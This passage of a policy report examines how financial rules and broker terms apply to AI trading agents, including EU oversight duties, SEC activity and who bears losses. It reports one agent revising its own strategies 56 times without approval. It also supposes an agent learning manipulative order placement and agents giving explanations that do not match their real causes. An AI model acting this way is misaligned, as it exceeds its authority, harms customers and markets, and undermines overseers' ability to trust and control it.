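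The requirement to authorise a substantial update is harder to meet with a language model, because the vendor may update the model without the firm knowing. The standards make a firm fully responsible for software it buys, so it can't simply blame the vendor for such a change. Pinning the model version and regularly rerunning saved cases would help the firm show that it had tried to detect changes.

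### The EU AI Act's human-oversight duty

The EU AI Act contains the most explicit legal duty of human oversight, but that duty does not apply to most trading agents. Companies that build high-risk AI systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

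The Act's list of high-risk uses has two entries specific to finance. One is assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, except to detect fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Share trading, portfolio management and investment research are not on the list. If a bank used the same model to decide who gets a loan and which shares to buy, this duty would cover only the loan decisions.

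The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it. For the listed uses, including credit and insurance, it now starts on 2 December 2027.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Must a person approve each trade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access rule | US brokers with access to a trading venue | Automatic limits before each order | No |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | FINRA's member brokers | Supervision suited to the business | No general requirement for agents |
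| RTS 6 | EU investment firms that trade by algorithm | Testing, limits, live monitoring, kill functionality | No |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Builders and users of high-risk systems | People able to understand, override and stop the system | No, and trading is not on the list |

### Other regulators' positions

Other regulators also hold the firm responsible when AI makes a decision. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market supervisors, wrote in a 2024 statement on retail investment services that management is responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and pointed to existing ones, such as its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

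Poultney (2026) reported in *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say* that four regulators, apparently all British, had also said that organisations remain responsible for the autonomous agents they deploy.

Singapore's central bank went further towards AI-specific guidance. Under its draft guidelines of November 2025, financial institutions would list their uses of AI, assess how much harm each could do, and match the controls to that risk. The draft covered agents as well as simpler uses. An agent with authority to trade would therefore need a different level of oversight from a tool that summarises research, even if both used the same model.

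In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance on model risk that introduced "effective challenge", in which people with enough expertise and influence question a model's assumptions and results. A reviewer who has seen only a fluent summary could hardly provide such a challenge. The guidance was written for banks, though, and long before language models.

### What brokers' terms say about an agent's mistakes

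For most retail customers, the broker's terms matter more than any of these rules when an agent loses money. Finder, a comparison website, examined the public disclosures for six products at five companies. All of the disclosures put the risk of investment decisions on the customer.

| Product | Who bears an agent's mistake | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, connected agents | The customer assumes all risk | Separate account; notice of every trade; support staff can compare the instruction with what the agent did |
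| Public, Agents | The customer must judge a strategy's suitability and check the instructions | The customer approves each agent before it starts |
| SoFi, Composer | The customer makes the final decision and bears the risk of departing from the strategy | The customer sets the rules and can backtest them |
| Coinbase for Agents | The customer takes full responsibility | Separate sub-account; limits on capital, assets and trade size |
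| Coinbase Advisor | The customer takes full responsibility for trading | Registered adviser; approval before any action |
| Webull, MCP server | The customer must check orders; Webull accepts no liability for losses from automated decisions | No separate account described |

The safeguards differ more than the liability terms. Suppose a customer has $40,000 and gives an agent $2,000 of it in a separate account that doesn't allow borrowing or short selling. The agent can lose at most $2,000. If the agent connects to the main account with no other limit, it can lose all $40,000. The customer bears the loss in both cases, but the separate account makes the maximum loss 95% smaller.

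Public has customers approve the agent rather than each trade, so they have to notice any flaw in the instructions before the agent starts, when there are no trades to look at. A dry run would make that approval more useful.

Finder's comparison predates Robinhood Agents, which the broker announced in September. Robinhood had described connected agents as third-party tools that it does not control, supervise or audit. That description is harder to apply to a service in Robinhood's own app, where the broker supplies the order tools and the choice of models.

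A broker's terms can't remove its legal duties. Section 29(a) of the US Securities Exchange Act voids any agreement to waive compliance with the Act or the rules under it. The market access rule therefore applies even if the customer has accepted "all risk". A broker that breaches the rule can be fined, but a fine paid to the government does not compensate the customer.

Compensation depends more on whether the broker recommended the trade. Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, a broker must act in a retail customer's best interest when it makes a recommendation. If an outside agent chose the share, the broker can argue that it only carried out an order. The table shows how the likely result depends on what went wrong.

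| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The customer's own agent misreads "sell if it falls 8%" and sells 100 shares | The customer |
| The agent orders 100 shares and the broker buys 1,000 | The broker, because it did not follow the order |
| A broker's own agent recommends an unsuitable share | The broker, if the customer proves a breach of duty |
| An investment adviser's agent makes an unsuitable trade for a client | The adviser, if the client proves a breach of duty |

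The outcomes in the third and fourth rows depend on what can be proved, and the firm usually holds most of the records. A customer of a US broker would typically have to take the claim to arbitration. Suing the model's vendor may not help much, since vendors' terms usually limit what a user can recover.

### Why SIPC does not cover a bad trade

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) is a non-profit body that protects customers when a US brokerage firm fails and their assets are missing. It covers up to $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 in cash. It does not cover a fall in an investment's value or losses from bad advice, according to Finder, though customers may expect it to cover such losses because brokers advertise their SIPC membership.

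Suppose an agent buys 100 shares at $46 and the price falls to $30. The customer has lost $1,600, but the account still holds all 100 shares, so SIPC has nothing to replace. If the broker then fails and the shares are missing, SIPC would try to restore the 100 shares or their value. It would not return the $1,600, because that loss came from the market. The same applies if the customer never intended the order, since the account holds what the agent bought.

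### The June 2026 letter to the SEC

These terms prompted questions from Congress soon after the products appeared. According to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, Public began rolling out its agents on 31 March 2026, Robinhood followed on 27 May and Coinbase on 11 June, and SoFi launched Composer in late June. On 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions to SEC chairman Paul Atkins.

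The lawmakers asked whether a customer's choice of a third-party agent reduces any of the broker's duties, and what liability developers bear when their agents trade for retail investors. They also asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser. Registration would bring duties such as keeping records and, for advisers, putting clients' interests first. A company that sells a general-purpose model might reasonably object that it doesn't know which customers use the model to trade.

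The lawmakers also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended trade approvals, transaction logs, a dispute process, or limits on funding, positions and order sizes. They asked whether it had assessed the risk of agents acting on invented information or social-media rumours, and whether similar agents could make markets more volatile. Finally, they asked whether the SEC's existing powers are sufficient or Congress needs to legislate.

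In the letter, the lawmakers also urged the SEC to return to the issues in its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology. The SEC had withdrawn that proposal in 2025. The lawmakers belonged to the minority party and had little power to make the SEC act.

They requested written answers by 31 July. Finder reported no public reply when it published its comparison of brokers' terms, and none appears to have become public since.

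### What US officials have said

SEC officials have mostly told firms to apply existing duties. Atkins compared today's questions about AI with earlier ones the agency had faced over new data technology in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets* (2026). Brian Daly, director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management, said in February that liability concerns were slowing AI adoption but "should not be insurmountable", according to Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026). He noted that the industry had dealt with similar concerns about quantitative models through disclosures and accepted compliance practices.

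Daly was more cautious about models that can carry out their own recommendations, which he said should not replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). He was speaking about proxy voting, in which advisers vote at company meetings for the investors whose shares they manage. His remark was not a rule on trading, but the same concern would apply to an agent that decides to sell a client's shares and then sells them.

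Jarvis (2026) reported that by October the division's director was advising firms not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands". The director said guidance could be "too limited and too late". This is realistic advice given how quickly the products change, but it leaves firms with the risk of guessing wrong. According to National Law Review, the SEC's examination priorities, released four days after Jarvis's article, include checking whether firms' use of AI fits their existing fiduciary, compliance and supervisory duties. Examiners will also check whether algorithms produce advice that suits investors' profiles.

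The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures and other derivatives, has been more open to new rules. Its chair, Michael Selig, said in May that the agency might regulate how exchanges and other firms it oversees use AI (Corso, 2026, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*). According to *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*, he saw a need for guardrails on trading and financial advice but did not want to stifle innovation. Such rules could cover an agent that trades oil futures, but would not normally cover one that buys ordinary shares.

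### Are the present rules enough?

The argument for keeping the present rules is that they apply to orders and firms, whatever technology the firm uses. A limit on order size rejects a $50,000 order from a $3,000 account whether a trader, a conventional program or an AI agent sent it. Regulators penalised Knight Capital and Citigroup without a rule for the particular mistake each firm had made. A duty to supervise would still apply after the technology changed, whereas a rule about prompts or a particular model design could be out of date within a year.

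This argument is strongest for a regulated firm using its own agent. The firm chose the agent, can test it and has a legal duty to control it. If the firm fails to control it, the problem is enforcement rather than a missing rule.

It is weaker where a rule depends on a person making a decision. Ruppert writes that agents lack people's tacit knowledge and may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. A supervisor can ask an employee why they placed a trade and use the answer to help predict their next one. An agent's explanation may not describe what caused the trade, and the model may have changed by the next one.

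Rules on staff are also hard to apply to an agent that changes its own strategies. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* refers to a requirement to register employees involved in designing, developing or significantly modifying algorithmic trading strategies. For a conventional program, a firm can usually name them. But AllPath's agent revised its own strategies 56 times in five weeks without approval. If a broker used such an agent, the responsible person could be the employee who wrote its instructions or the one who switched off approval, and it might be that nobody had read the revisions. The firm could solve this by naming someone, but that would mean little if that person never saw the changes.

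Market manipulation is even harder to prove, because US law generally requires some form of intent. An agent could learn that placing and cancelling orders moves the price in its favour, even though neither the customer nor the broker asked for this. It may then be difficult to show that any person intended to manipulate the market, though regulators could still act against a firm for poor supervision.

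The clearest gap in the rules concerns retail customers. Brokers' terms treat the customer as the decision-maker, but how much the customer actually decides varies widely. Anderson (2026), in *AI, Cybersecurity And Digital Assets*, argues that the legal analysis should depend on how much authority someone has given the system. Telling it to buy a set quantity at a set price may be just an easier way to place a familiar order, but letting it devise a strategy from overnight news and execute the trades raises different questions about duties and registration.

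Some of Robinhood's sample prompts specify the trade, while others leave it to the agent. A customer who tells an agent to buy $100 of a share whenever it drops 2% has chosen the share, the amount and the condition, so it is reasonable for that customer to bear the loss. A customer who asks for a bull and bear thesis and lets the agent trade on it has chosen little beyond the budget. Under terms that assign "all risk" to the customer, both bear the full loss.

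Who bears the loss also affects who prevents it. Suppose a better check on repeated orders would cost a broker $200,000 a year and prevent $750,000 in losses, an average of $5 on each of 150,000 agent accounts. The check is worthwhile, but a broker that bears none of the losses gains only in reputation and may not pay for it. If the broker had to bear even a third of those losses, the check would save it $250,000, giving it a reason to install the check. Making the broker bear every loss would go too far, because customers could then let their agents take risks at the broker's expense.

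That suggests a narrow rule would be more useful than a general law on AI trading. It could make brokers liable for losses from faults they can prevent cheaply for all their customers, such as duplicate orders, stale prices in the broker's own data feed, or trades above a limit the customer set. Customers would still bear the loss when a share they let the agent choose falls in price.

Even a narrow rule would need a way to identify agents. If regulators required approval only for orders from agents, a customer's agent could log in under the customer's name and click the same buttons a person would. The broker might then be unable to tell whether an order needed approval. Limits on accounts avoid this problem because they apply whether a person or an agent places the order.
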